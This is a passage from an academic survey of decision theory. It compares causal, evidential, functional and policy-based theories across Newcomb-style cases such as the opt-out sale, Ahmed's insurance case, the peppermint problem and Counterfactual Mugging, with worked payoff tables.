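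In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always $1,000 better than taking one, so the agent takes both. But in the sale, if the buyer supposes he has bought B1, he expects to be $0.25 worse off than if he had bought nothing. If he supposes he has bought nothing, he expects to be at least $1.25 worse off than if he had bought B1. So Gallow's theory ranks buying B1 above buying nothing, and it ranks buying B2 above buying nothing for the same reason. The buyer therefore gets stable advice to make a purchase that loses money on average, and because he knows this on Monday, he pays the $0.20.

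Stability also has drawbacks. Gallow acknowledges that the theory recommends a causally dominated act in some unusual cases. He also argues, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, that no plausible stable theory can satisfy the Sure Thing Principle, which says that if you would prefer one option whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer it now.

### Giving up causal dominance

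An evidential decision theorist buys nothing on Tuesday and, because she expects this, doesn't pay on Monday. But she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, which a causal decision theorist sees as giving up $1,000 for no gain.

An evidential decision theorist can also lose money to a different scheme, XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Levinstein consider fatal to EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether she does, and sends her a letter in only two cases: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and won't pay. If she gets the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that she has no termites, so EDT tells her to pay. The predictor can therefore collect $1,000 from her whenever her house has no termites. A causal decision theorist refuses to pay, because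 paying does nothing about the termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also refuses the blackmailer. The agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. An accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function, so a different output would mean a different prediction. Whether there are termites, however, does not depend on the function's output.

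Functional decision theory agrees with EDT that the buyer in the sale should decline both offers. If the function's output were "buy B1", the seller would probably have predicted that and left B1 empty. The theory also gives each option in Newcomb's problem the same value as EDT does. But a function can't have any output other than the one it has, so the agent has to reason about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of how to do this in general.

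Cooper and colleagues try to get similar results while keeping CDT's formula. They build on the suggestion that an agent should take seriously the possibility that she is a simulation the predictor is running to find out what she will do. If she thinks this is 50% likely in Newcomb's problem, CDT values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both, because if she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it. They prove that, under certain conditions, beliefs of this kind allow CDT to recommend the policy that would have been best in advance by EDT's standards.

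However, these beliefs don't lead a buyer to decline if he has no coin. Suppose the seller simulates him perfectly and he is certain that he will buy nothing. If he is the real buyer, both boxes are full and buying one would gain him $2. If he is the simulation, buying one would only change what she puts in the boxes for a real buyer who isn't going to buy. So buying still looks better than declining.

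### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

EDT gives up causal dominance but is still dynamically inconsistent. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor has put $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both boxes full.

An evidential decision theorist who sees the million no longer needs evidence that it is there. She takes both boxes, because that gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. A 99% accurate predictor will nearly always have foreseen this and left the second box empty, in which case she leaves with $1,000.

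Before looking, she sees things differently. Suppose she would take the $1,000 if the second box turned out to be empty. If she commits to leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full, she can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010,

and if she is going to take both, she can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

By her own calculation, the commitment is worth $979,010. If she can't commit herself, she would pay for a blindfold, because she would take only one box if she couldn't see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming in a theory of rational choice, since a rational agent shouldn't expect true information to make her worse off.

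They point out that the same reasoning applies to Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take him to the city if he is going to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in the city, neither CDT nor EDT gives him a reason to pay. He knows this in the desert, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him there.

Under functional decision theory, the agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. She still asks which output of her decision function for "both boxes are full" would lead to the best result, and she gets the same two figures, $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses among policies that specify an act for each thing she might observe.

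An evidential decision theorist could likewise choose a policy before looking into the boxes and then follow it. She would nearly always get the million, but she would have to leave behind $1,000 that she could see, even though she would take it if she followed ordinary EDT at that point.

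## Whether choosing by policy leaves the agent better off

An evidential decision theorist facing the transparent boxes calculates that she gains $979,010 if she settles on a policy before she looks. Causal decision theorists can't count on a similar gain, and in some sequences choosing by policy leaves them poorer.

A fair way to compare the agents is by the average amount each kind would take home if many of them went through the same sequence of choices, with a predictor as accurate as the case specifies. Both sides accept these averages as forecasts, though causal decision theorists reject them as a guide to choice. Some of the figures appear in the papers, and the rest are calculated from the papers' payoffs. In every case, policy-CDT agents judge their policies at the first choice.

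### When only the first choice differs

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's opt-out case, a buyer who follows act-by-act CDT pays $0.20 on Monday, while one who follows policy-CDT buys a box on Tuesday and loses $0.25 on average.

The act-by-act buyer comes out ahead whatever the numbers. Let q be the seller's accuracy. The box he would buy holds $3 with probability 1 − q, so buying it earns him an average of

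3(1 − q) − 1 = 2 − 3q dollars.

On Monday the act-by-act buyer compares this figure with the fee and pays only if the fee is the smaller loss. So whenever the two buyers choose differently, the policy-CDT buyer does worse on average. If the seller were right 90% of the time and still charged $0.20 to call off the sale, the policy-CDT buyer would lose $0.70 on average, while the act-by-act buyer would lose only the fee.

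Two Rooms works the same way with larger sums: $35 under act-by-act CDT and, if the Frustrater is nearly perfect, about $0 under policy-CDT.

In both cases the act-by-act agent profits from accurately predicting her own later choice. An agent who follows policy-CDT does not use this prediction, and she loses money as a result because the later choice is bad and she still makes it.

### Ahmed's insurance case

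In Spencer's version of Ahmed's insurance case, the two agents make different second choices. The agent first takes one box or both, as in Newcomb's problem, and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw that choice. The predictor is right 90% of the time. At the outset, she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold $50 or a $50 debt. The last two columns give the causal expected utility of each policy, calculated first from her initial beliefs and then from her beliefs after she has taken her first act as evidence.

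| Policy | Box holds $50 | Box holds a debt | Value before first act | Value after first act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $75 | −$125 | −$25 | $55 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $135 | −$65 | $35 | −$45 |

An agent who follows act-by-act CDT knows she will bet that the predictor is right, whichever boxes she takes. At the first choice she therefore compares only the two policies that end in that bet. Taking one box and then making the bet is worth −$25, and taking both boxes and then making it is worth −$15, so she takes both boxes, makes the bet and loses $15 for certain. If she had taken one box and made the opposite bet, she would have gained $25 for certain.

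In Spencer's game between an agent's earlier and later selves, the earlier self does better by taking both boxes, whichever bet the later self makes. She gets −$15 rather than −$25 if the later self bets that the predictor was right, and $35 rather than $25 if the later self bets that it was wrong. The later self does better by betting that the predictor was right, which gets her $55 rather than $25 if the earlier self took one box, and −$15 rather than −$45 if she took both. They therefore end up with −$15, although both would prefer the $25 they would get if the earlier self took one box and the later self bet that the predictor was wrong. Spencer uses this prisoner's dilemma to defend sure losses.

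Under policy-CDT, she picks the policy worth $35, which is to take both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong. She loses $65 the nine times in ten that he was right and wins $135 otherwise, for an average of −$45. She avoids a sure loss of $15 but accepts an average loss three times as large. She also passes up the sure $25, which ranked second by her initial beliefs.

The result depends heavily on those beliefs. Spencer calculates that if the agent's credence in the debt is below 45%, act-by-act CDT leads her to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, which earns her $55 on average. Policy-CDT leads her to take the sure $25 only if her credence in the debt is above 55%.

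| Initial credence in the debt | Act-by-act CDT earns | Policy-CDT earns |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | $55 | −$45 |
| Between 45% and 55% | −$15 | −$45 |
| Above 55% | −$15 | $25 |

These figures assume that her beliefs don't change before she acts. If they change as she deliberates, leaning toward taking both boxes makes the debt seem more likely, which strengthens the case for both boxes under act-by-act CDT but weakens it under policy-CDT. Suppose she follows policy-CDT and wavers until the two undominated policies look equally good, and the predictor foresees with the same 90% accuracy how many boxes she will end up taking. She then loses about $14 on average, almost exactly what she would have lost under act-by-act CDT.

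### Gallow's three-box cycle

Policy-CDT does save the agent money in Gallow's three-box cycle, where she can pay $60 to swap the box she has picked for the next one in the circle. This holds even though Gallow's predictor is right only 80% of the time, with his mistakes split equally between the other two boxes.

Under CDT, swapping is then worth $10 more than keeping, whatever she expects to do. The box she ends up with has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of holding $100 and a 10% chance of holding a bill for $100. It is worth $0 on average, and she has paid $60 for it. An agent who follows policy-CDT keeps whichever box she picks and breaks even on average.

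Gallow also shows that an act-by-act agent would pay $60 to have the boxes offered in a different order. Suppose someone offers her A and, if she refuses it, a choice between B and C. She knows that she would choose C over B, and she prefers A to C, so she takes A. If she is instead offered B first, and then a choice between A and C if she refuses, she takes B, because she would otherwise end up with A. She values B at $70 more than A, so she pays $60 to get the second order. But in the first order she could have refused A and taken B for free. That sequence dominates paying, so policy-CDT never recommends paying.

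Schwarz rejects Gallow's comparison with a tragedy of the commons and instead blames the set-up for favouring people who don't swap. By the time of the second choice, an agent who is going to swap can probably trade her box only for an empty one, while an agent who is going to keep hers could probably trade it for $100. By CDT's standards, the agent who keeps her box has better options but makes the wrong choice.

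This doesn't justify paying the $60, however. The predictor forecasts only which box she will end up with, so in Schwarz's own payoff table the boxes have the same contents whether she takes A and swaps it for B or takes B and keeps it. She ends up with the same box either way, but one route costs her $60 more. Schwarz concedes that, strictly speaking, causal decision theorists don't face worse options at the first choice.

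### A coin that makes the policy worse

The predictor's treatment of the agent matters much more in Schwarz's variant of Ahmed's original insurance case. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. The bets have the same stakes as in Spencer's version. In Schwarz's variant, she can also toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always predicts her choice correctly, but he can't predict how the coin will land.

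| Policy | Box holds $100 | Box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet he was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet he was wrong | $125 | $25 |

The payoffs for tossing are averages over heads and tails.

An agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT and makes her choices one at a time takes one box, then bets that the predictor was right. The predictor foresaw this, so she collects $125.

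She can't settle on the same two acts as a policy. If she were sure of following it, she would be sure that the $100 was there, and taking both boxes with the opposite bet would bring her $175. But if she were sure of doing that, she would expect an empty box and prefer the guaranteed $75, which would make her expect a full one again. The only ratifiable policy is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. The box is then full half the time, and she averages

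½ × $125 + ½ × $25 = $75.

Schwarz explains the missing $50 by separating what the agent does with the box from what she is likely to find in it. If the box holds $100, both ways of choosing average $125. If it is empty, the policy earns $25 and the separate choices lose $75. So the policy does at least as well whatever the box contains. But the predictor always fills the box for an agent who will take only the box, and fills it only half the time for an agent who will toss a coin. Schwarz concludes that the agent shouldn't bind her later choice at the start, even if she could.

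The $125 depends on the best-equilibrium rule. Permissive CDT also lets her take both boxes and bet that the predictor was right, which earns only $25. Without the coin, no policy is ratifiable. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz considers this case on the assumption that the predictor can foresee how her indecision will end. The only stable state, worth $75, is indecision between the two policies that include betting he was right, even though other policies dominate both.

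### Avoiding dominated policies and earning more

The table uses even starting odds for the insurance case, an 80% accurate predictor for the cycle, and best-equilibrium CDT for the coin variant. The last column gives the average for an agent who follows ordinary EDT at each choice.

| Sequence | Act-by-act CDT | Policy-CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out case | −$0.20 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Two Rooms | $35 | about $0 | $40 |
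| Insurance case (Spencer's version) | −$15 | −$45 | $55 |
| Three-box cycle | −$60 | $0 | $0 |
| Coin variant | $125 | about $75 | $125 |

Policy-CDT never selects a dominated policy, yet it beats act-by-act CDT only in the cycle. Dominance concerns what two policies pay when the boxes hold the same things. Average earnings also depend on how often an agent who follows each policy meets each arrangement of the boxes. For a policy π, the average is

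Σ P(k | π) · V(π and k), summing over dependency hypotheses k.

If π′ dominates π, then V(π′ and k) is higher than V(π and k) for every k. But π′ may still earn less, because P(k | π′) can put more weight on worse hypotheses than P(k | π) does. The coin variant is nearly a pure example of this. Tossing the coin and betting against the predictor pays at least as much as the separate choices whatever the box holds, but it earns $50 less because the box is more often empty.

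In the opt-out case, Two Rooms and the insurance case, the agent ranks a gamble above a better available policy only because she ignores what taking the gamble would indicate about the boxes. In Gallow's cycle, by contrast, she keeps a box that she could also have got by swapping. The predictor treats the two policies alike, so she saves the full $60.

EDT's figures are high for the same reason. An evidential decision theorist who ranks whole policies uses the weights P(k | π), so her top-ranked policy has, by definition, the highest average earnings. In these five sequences, she earns just as much by following EDT one choice at a time.

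### Whether the agents had equal opportunities

Causal decision theorists have long answered figures like these by saying that predictors offer different agents different options. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, gives the example of an observer who puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and other people tend to take both. The blue-eyed people get rich because of their eyes, and they forgo $1,000 whenever they take only one box. Wells argues that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are in the same position, except that they get the million because of some neural property that a brain scan can detect.

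Wells thinks that earnings are sometimes relevant. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. One man takes the box for free each month and gains $1,000 on average. Another insists on paying $3,000 for it each month and loses $2,000 on average. They had equal opportunities, so the difference in their earnings reflects how well they chose.

By this standard, little excuses policy-CDT's record against act-by-act CDT. Both buyers in the opt-out case would take a box on Tuesday, so the seller has no reason to fill the boxes differently for them. The Frustrater expects both agents to take a box if they enter Room 2. In the insurance case, with even starting odds, both agents take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts this. The policy-CDT agent can blame her lower earnings on what the predictor gave her only in the coin variant. In the opt-out case, someone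 who walks away gets $0 whatever the boxes contain, so neither buyer can blame the boxes for his doing worse than that.

EDT doesn't always win such comparisons. Wells adds a light to the game with the cheque and the invoice. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, a reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box or take it for free. He turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a second coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

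Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying for the box would prove that it holds the cheque, and if the light is off, taking it for free would prove that it holds the invoice. EDT therefore recommends paying whether the light is on or off, which would lose her $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000 on average. Wells counts this as a fair comparison because the predictor did not influence the contents of the box.

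Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's objection that the two agents don't start in the same position because each knows which theory she will follow at the second choice. Weatherson answers that people who take one box and those who take both also start Newcomb's problem with different beliefs about what the boxes contain. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, evidential decision theorists lose their favourite argument.

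Weatherson then offers a case without that difference. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down" to a demon, who has predicted her strategy but hasn't seen the coin. The demon then guesses how it landed. After heads everyone says "up", which pays at least 40, while "down" pays 0. After tails, EDT recommends "down", which almost certainly pays 44. But a player who says "up" only after heads reveals how the coin landed, so she gets just 40 after heads and averages 42. Under Gallow's version of CDT she always says "up", so the demon has to guess at random. In a quarter of games the coin lands heads, he guesses tails and she wins 400, which brings her average to 127.

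If that prize were less than 60, EDT would earn more. Yet the two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when nobody can win the prize. Weatherson takes this to show that defenders of EDT can't consistently appeal to average earnings. An evidential decision theorist could avoid both losses by choosing a whole policy at the start. She would look at Wells's light and take the box for free whatever it showed, and she would decide before Weatherson's coin landed always to say "up".

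### Success as a test of decision theories

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, uses a case called Newcomb's Revenge to raise a difficulty for ranking theories by what they earn over every problem an agent could meet. A demon finds out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if the agent would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the revenge problem, so people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000 and people who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks the two problems are equally far-fetched, and that we can't say which disposition pays more without knowing which problem we are more likely to face.

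A commenter on the post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, which is much like Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that such everyday cases look like Newcomb's problem only if we forget that people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputations. Neither had figures. The commenter is surely right that the mix of problems an agent faces matters, but that makes the best theory depend on the agent's surroundings.

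Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can earn the most in every situation, since someone could always reward people for using a rival theory. They use a narrower test, which an agent fails if she loses money when she could have walked away without losing any. Nobody loses money in Newcomb's Revenge, but both versions of CDT fail the test in the opt-out case, where one is certain to lose money and the other loses money on average.

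*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) gives the fullest defence of judging theories by success. It compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who wants to know what a drug does, and describes two thought experiments on Newcomb's problem. The first varies only the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. The second varies the theory that people follow and lets the predictions respond, so people whose theory recommends one box get about $1,000,000, while those whose theory recommends two get about $1,000. Greene favours the second experiment because it would be odd if being rational were a further handicap once we have set aside differences in knowledge, ability and luck.

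Greene also rejects the old complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Greene thinks that anyone who believes rationality means choosing the most effective act should accept that rational agents end up poorer.

The test is fair only if agents' beliefs match the real chances, agents have unlimited ability to reason, and nobody rewards or punishes them merely for the theory they follow. The last condition rules out a demon who kills causal decision theorists, just as poisoning the patients who receive a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. It doesn't seem to rule out Newcomb's Revenge, since the demon in that case responds to what people would do, not to their theory. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every admissible case, in which case we would have to compare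 theories over some chosen set of problems.

On the five sequences in the table, this test mostly favours act-by-act CDT over policy-CDT, but the insurance case may not qualify. An agent who assigns the debt a 50% chance and then takes both boxes is wrong about that chance, because it is 90% for people who take both boxes.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a comparison of this kind a mathematical form. Let d be a decision theory and U(d) the utility a person would get if someone made her follow it. Sjölander ranks theories by E(U(d)), the average over a population, as a policy-maker might when deciding which theory schools should teach. The proofs need two assumptions:

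1. People are right about whatever their theory has them consider.
2. A theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

Given both assumptions, CDT earns at least as much as any theory that gives everyone the same advice, which includes EDT when people's beliefs are correct. However, Sjölander defines CDT by average effects in the population, and proposes "personal decision theory", under which each person maximises her own utility instead. Given the same assumptions, no theory earns more than personal decision theory. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the first assumption then requires each person to know exactly what she would get from every act.

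The second assumption fails when a predictor responds to how people decide. Sjölander therefore treats Newcomb's problem separately. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if people followed CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains them the small prize x and lowers their chance of the large prize z by Δ, so CDT earns more only if

Δ < x/z.

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the limit for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on traits that a change of theory wouldn't alter, such as age and education, Δ is 0 and CDT does better. If the agent's theory determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT does much better.

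Sjölander covers only single choices and leaves repeated ones to future research, but the same distinction applies to Schwarz's coin variant. Suppose an agent has been making her choices separately, and the predictor has already put $100 in the box. If she switches to policy-CDT now, she still averages $125, but she would have averaged $75 if she had switched before the prediction.

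## When a policy is judged and which choices it covers

An agent who wants to follow the best policy must also decide when to compare policies. In the opt-out case, the buyer has so far compared his four policies on Monday, after the seller filled the boxes. He gets different advice if he compares them two days earlier.

### The opt-out case from two points in time

Suppose the buyer compares his policies on Saturday, and the seller's prediction on Sunday will respond to whatever he settles on. He can't hold her prediction fixed, because his policy is now one of its causes. But he can hold fixed whether she will predict correctly, since the probability of that is 0.75 whichever policy he picks. Buying B1 loses him $1 if she is right and gains him $2 if she is wrong:

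U(decline, buy B1) = 0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25

The Monday figures below assume he thinks she is equally likely to have predicted B1 or B2.

| Policy | Judged on Monday | Judged on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Decline, buy B1 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Decline, buy B2 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Decline, buy nothing | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is to decline and buy a box if policies are judged on Monday, but to decline and buy nothing, which costs him nothing, if they are judged on Saturday. Both columns use the causal formula and differ only in their dependency hypotheses, which are about what the boxes contain on Monday and about how the seller's prediction will respond to his policy on Saturday.

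The seller and an evidential decision theorist would also give the Saturday figures. By evaluating policies at the earlier time, the buyer avoids both the average loss of $0.25 and the sure loss of $0.20. But an agent who judges her policies before Newcomb's predictor has examined her will take one box for the same reason, so a causal decision theorist who wants to keep taking both boxes can't use this remedy.

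It isn't enough for the evaluation point to come before the prediction. It has to come before the seller collects the information she uses. If she predicts from the buyer's old school records, Saturday is too late. Suppose he thinks there is a probability r that her prediction will respond to the policy he settles on, and that otherwise she will rely on old records, which he thinks are equally likely to point to B1 or B2. Buying B1 is then worth

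r × (−$0.25) + (1 − r) × $0.50 = $0.50 − $0.75r.

Buying nothing is the best policy on Saturday only if r is more than two-thirds.

### A peppermint on Thursday

Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a problem for any version of policy-CDT that judges policies just before the first choice. On Thursday, an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem, with the prediction based only on that scan. On Thursday she can't bind herself to anything, and she thinks it very unlikely that the scan or Newcomb's problem will happen.

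Her first choice is about the peppermint, so she judges her policies from Thursday, when they can still affect the scan. Suppose she thinks she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing the Saturday problem, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Planning to take one box then adds 0.001 × $990,000 = $990 to the value of a policy, while planning to take both adds $11. Planning to take one box is better at any chance above zero. Without the peppermint, her first choice would come on Saturday, after the scan, and policy-CDT would recommend taking both boxes.

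The peppermint therefore determines what she should do on Saturday, although eating it neither affects the boxes nor provides evidence about them. This violates separability, the requirement that the rational choice depends only on what lies ahead. Suppose two women reach Saturday with the same beliefs and goals after the same scan, but only one of them had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. Under policy-CDT they should choose differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that policy-CDT can also make a person's choice depend on situations she might have faced but didn't.

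McClennen's resolute chooser also violates separability, but he can at least cite an earlier resolution. On Thursday, the woman with the peppermint made no resolution about the boxes and may hardly have thought about them.

Almost everyone has made some choice before any scan. If such choices count, policy-CDT recommends taking one box in nearly every realistic version of Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that causal decision theorists would find this unacceptable. A causal decision theorist will want to say that the choice about the peppermint isn't part of the problem, but then she needs a rule for when a problem begins.

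One possible rule is that the agent judges her policies afresh whenever she loses influence over something that affects her payoffs. She would then judge her Saturday policy from just after the scan and take both boxes, with or without a peppermint. The buyer would judge his policies from just after the seller's prediction, so he would still not opt out.

Under this rule, however, the agent can again pay for something she could have had for free. If someone offers on Thursday to bind her to taking one box, she compares the $990,000 she expects if bound with the $11,000 she expects if left to choose on Saturday, so she would pay up to $979,000. Taking one box without paying would leave her better off by the whole fee, but she can't consider that policy because the policies she evaluates on Thursday only cover choices up to Friday's scan.

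### Whether a policy can span two people

If the buyer's wife makes Monday's choice and both spouses follow CDT, she pays the $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear what policy-CDT should recommend in this version.

If a policy covers only one person's choices, the wife has two policies, paying and declining. She has to predict her husband's purchase. He chooses only on Tuesday, so under policy-CDT he will buy a box, and she values declining at −$0.25. She therefore pays, and the couple lose $0.20 for certain, although each of them followed the best policy available.

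If a policy can cover both people's choices, the couple have the same four policies as the single buyer and get the same advice. She declines, he buys a box, and they lose $0.25 on average.

Meacham sketches a theory that allows this kind of coordination. A "global comprehensive strategy" assigns a complete strategy to every possible agent. Each agent finds the global strategy with the highest expected utility and does her own part in it. All agents use the same objective prior (the probabilities a rational agent with no evidence should have), but each uses her own utilities.

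This works for the couple because they want the same thing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner would most prefer the global strategy in which she defects and the other cooperates, so both would defect. The theory also requires a single correct prior for everyone, and many philosophers doubt there is one.

The main argument for policy-CDT is that an agent should value her present and future acts alike. This doesn't favour extending policies to two people, because the wife can value her own acts this way while treating her husband's as events. But the couple loses the same $0.20 as the single buyer. Someone who adopts policy-CDT because sure losses are irrational therefore has to extend it to the couple or explain why their loss is excusable and the single buyer's isn't. The obvious explanation is that the wife can't make her husband's choice for him, but defenders of act-by-act CDT already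 excuse the single buyer's loss in the same way.

### Theories that fix an early evaluation point

A peppermint can't shift the evaluation point if a theory fixes one early moment for all of an agent's choices. Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" goes back to the agent's initial credences. A comprehensive strategy in this theory gives an act for every decision problem she could face, where a decision problem consists of her credences at the time, her utilities and the acts available. The value of a strategy S is

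Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w), summing over possible worlds w,

where ic gives her initial credences and iu her initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder. If we read ic(w : S) as her credence in w given S, we get an evidential theory, and if we read it as her credence on the causal supposition of S, we get a causal one. At each choice she does whatever the best strategy prescribes.

Meacham thinks using the first credences a person actually had would be arbitrary. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. A second version of the theory uses her current utilities and, if she is unsure what her initial credences were, averages over what they might have been.

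Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should act on what she believes now. He answers that she does, in one sense, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different current beliefs. What she has learned determines which part of the strategy applies, but doesn't affect how she ranks strategies. He also admits that the theory has unattractive results. For example, it implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar for the atmosphere, even if she expects to give in and drink there, because it ranks strategies by how well things would go if she kept to them.

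In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett objects to using ur-priors. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers want to reason from an earlier time, when their policy could still affect the prediction. They can do this with the beliefs they have now, so they don't need to imagine having no evidence.

Barnett's own theory, policy-based causal decision theory, represents a decision problem as a causal graph. Ordinary CDT intervenes on the node for the agent's act. Barnett adds an earlier node, POLICY, which influences both the act and any predictions of it, and intervenes there instead. The value of an act a is

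Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) · u(o), summing over outcomes o.

Here π_a means being the kind of agent who does a in the present problem, and Cr gives the agent's credences. In Newcomb's problem, being the kind of agent who takes one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box, so she takes one box.

The POLICY node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program this is its original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin, and for a human it is some collection of neurons. The node can't stand for anything earlier, because an agent has no control over the programmer who wrote her code or over the initial state of the universe, even if these determined everything she does.

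The exact position of the node can change the advice. In a case from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, a researcher has a copy of an artificial agent's source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays him $100 to deactivate it, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he has the code, but before he decides, the agent can modify itself so that it always refuses. If the agent assigns probability p to the virus being released, its expected value under ordinary CDT is −$150p if it modifies itself and −$100p if it doesn't, so it doesn't modify itself.

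Soares and Fallenstein think a policy-based causal agent would reason the same way, because its present choice can't affect the researcher's copy. Barnett disagrees, because the original code caused both the copy and the agent's choice. If POLICY stands for that code, the agent causes the researcher not to release the virus by being the kind of agent that refuses.

Barnett's policies are also much narrower than Meacham's. Two of them count as different only if they prescribe different acts in the present problem. A case suggested by the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows why. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to an agent. If she preregistered last year, she gets $100 off, but she can't remember whether she did. Preregistering and then joining would have gained her $50, which makes it the best policy over both years. But if her credence that she preregistered is p, joining now is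 worth

p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50,

so she should join only if p is at least one half. An agent who did her part in the best two-year policy would join even if she was almost certain she hadn't preregistered. Barnett avoids this by treating last year's act as something outside the policy.

If the buyer in the opt-out case uses Barnett's formula, he doesn't need a policy that covers both days. On Tuesday, buying nothing is worth $0 and buying a box is worth −$0.25, because being the kind of buyer who takes B1 probably causes the seller to leave B1 empty. He foresees on Monday that he will buy nothing, so he declines to pay the opt-out fee. He saves this money because the formula evaluates his choices from an early point.

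In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher develops a third approach from Gauthier's work. On Gauthier's view, as Parfit (2001) summarises it, we should aim to benefit ourselves with our dispositions rather than our acts, and a disposition is rational if we can expect that having it will be best for us. Fisher judges dispositions from a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the predictor's visit. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. He doesn't think intuitions about cases strongly favour either his theory or CDT.

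Critics of Fisher's theory ask what happens if the predictor makes his prediction before the agent is born. Meacham uses the same case to show that even a causal decision theorist who could bind herself from birth would take both boxes and get only $1,000. Moving the critical point back before the agent's birth doesn't solve the problem, because she has no disposition at that time to evaluate. Barnett's theory has the same limit, because the POLICY node can't be earlier than the first thing that implements the agent's decision procedure.

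### The price of ignoring what one has seen

An agent who judges policies from an early point sometimes has to set aside what she has learned since. Barnett illustrates this with the Curious Benefactor, a version of Vladimir Nesov's 2009 puzzle "Counterfactual Mugging". A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will give the agent $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $5 had it landed tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains all this to her and asks for the $5.

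Both CDT and EDT tell her to refuse. She knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would cost her $5 and bring her nothing. Under Barnett's theory, she evaluates her policy from before the toss and gives heads and tails equal weight:

U(pay) = ½ × (−$5) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

U(refuse) = ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

So she pays. The formula alone doesn't require this, because she could apply it with the coin set to tails, and refusing would then come out best. Barnett therefore adds a rule that she must ignore anything she observed between the time of the POLICY node and the time of her act. She uses her observations only to see which part of her policy applies.

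Barnett considers the worry that a swindler could exploit her by tossing the coin until it landed tails and then asking for $5. She would refuse, because this would be a different decision problem, in which nobody ever wins the million. The more serious objection is that she is giving up money for the sake of a world she knows isn't the actual one. Barnett accepts this and admits she has no compelling argument for paying in this case.

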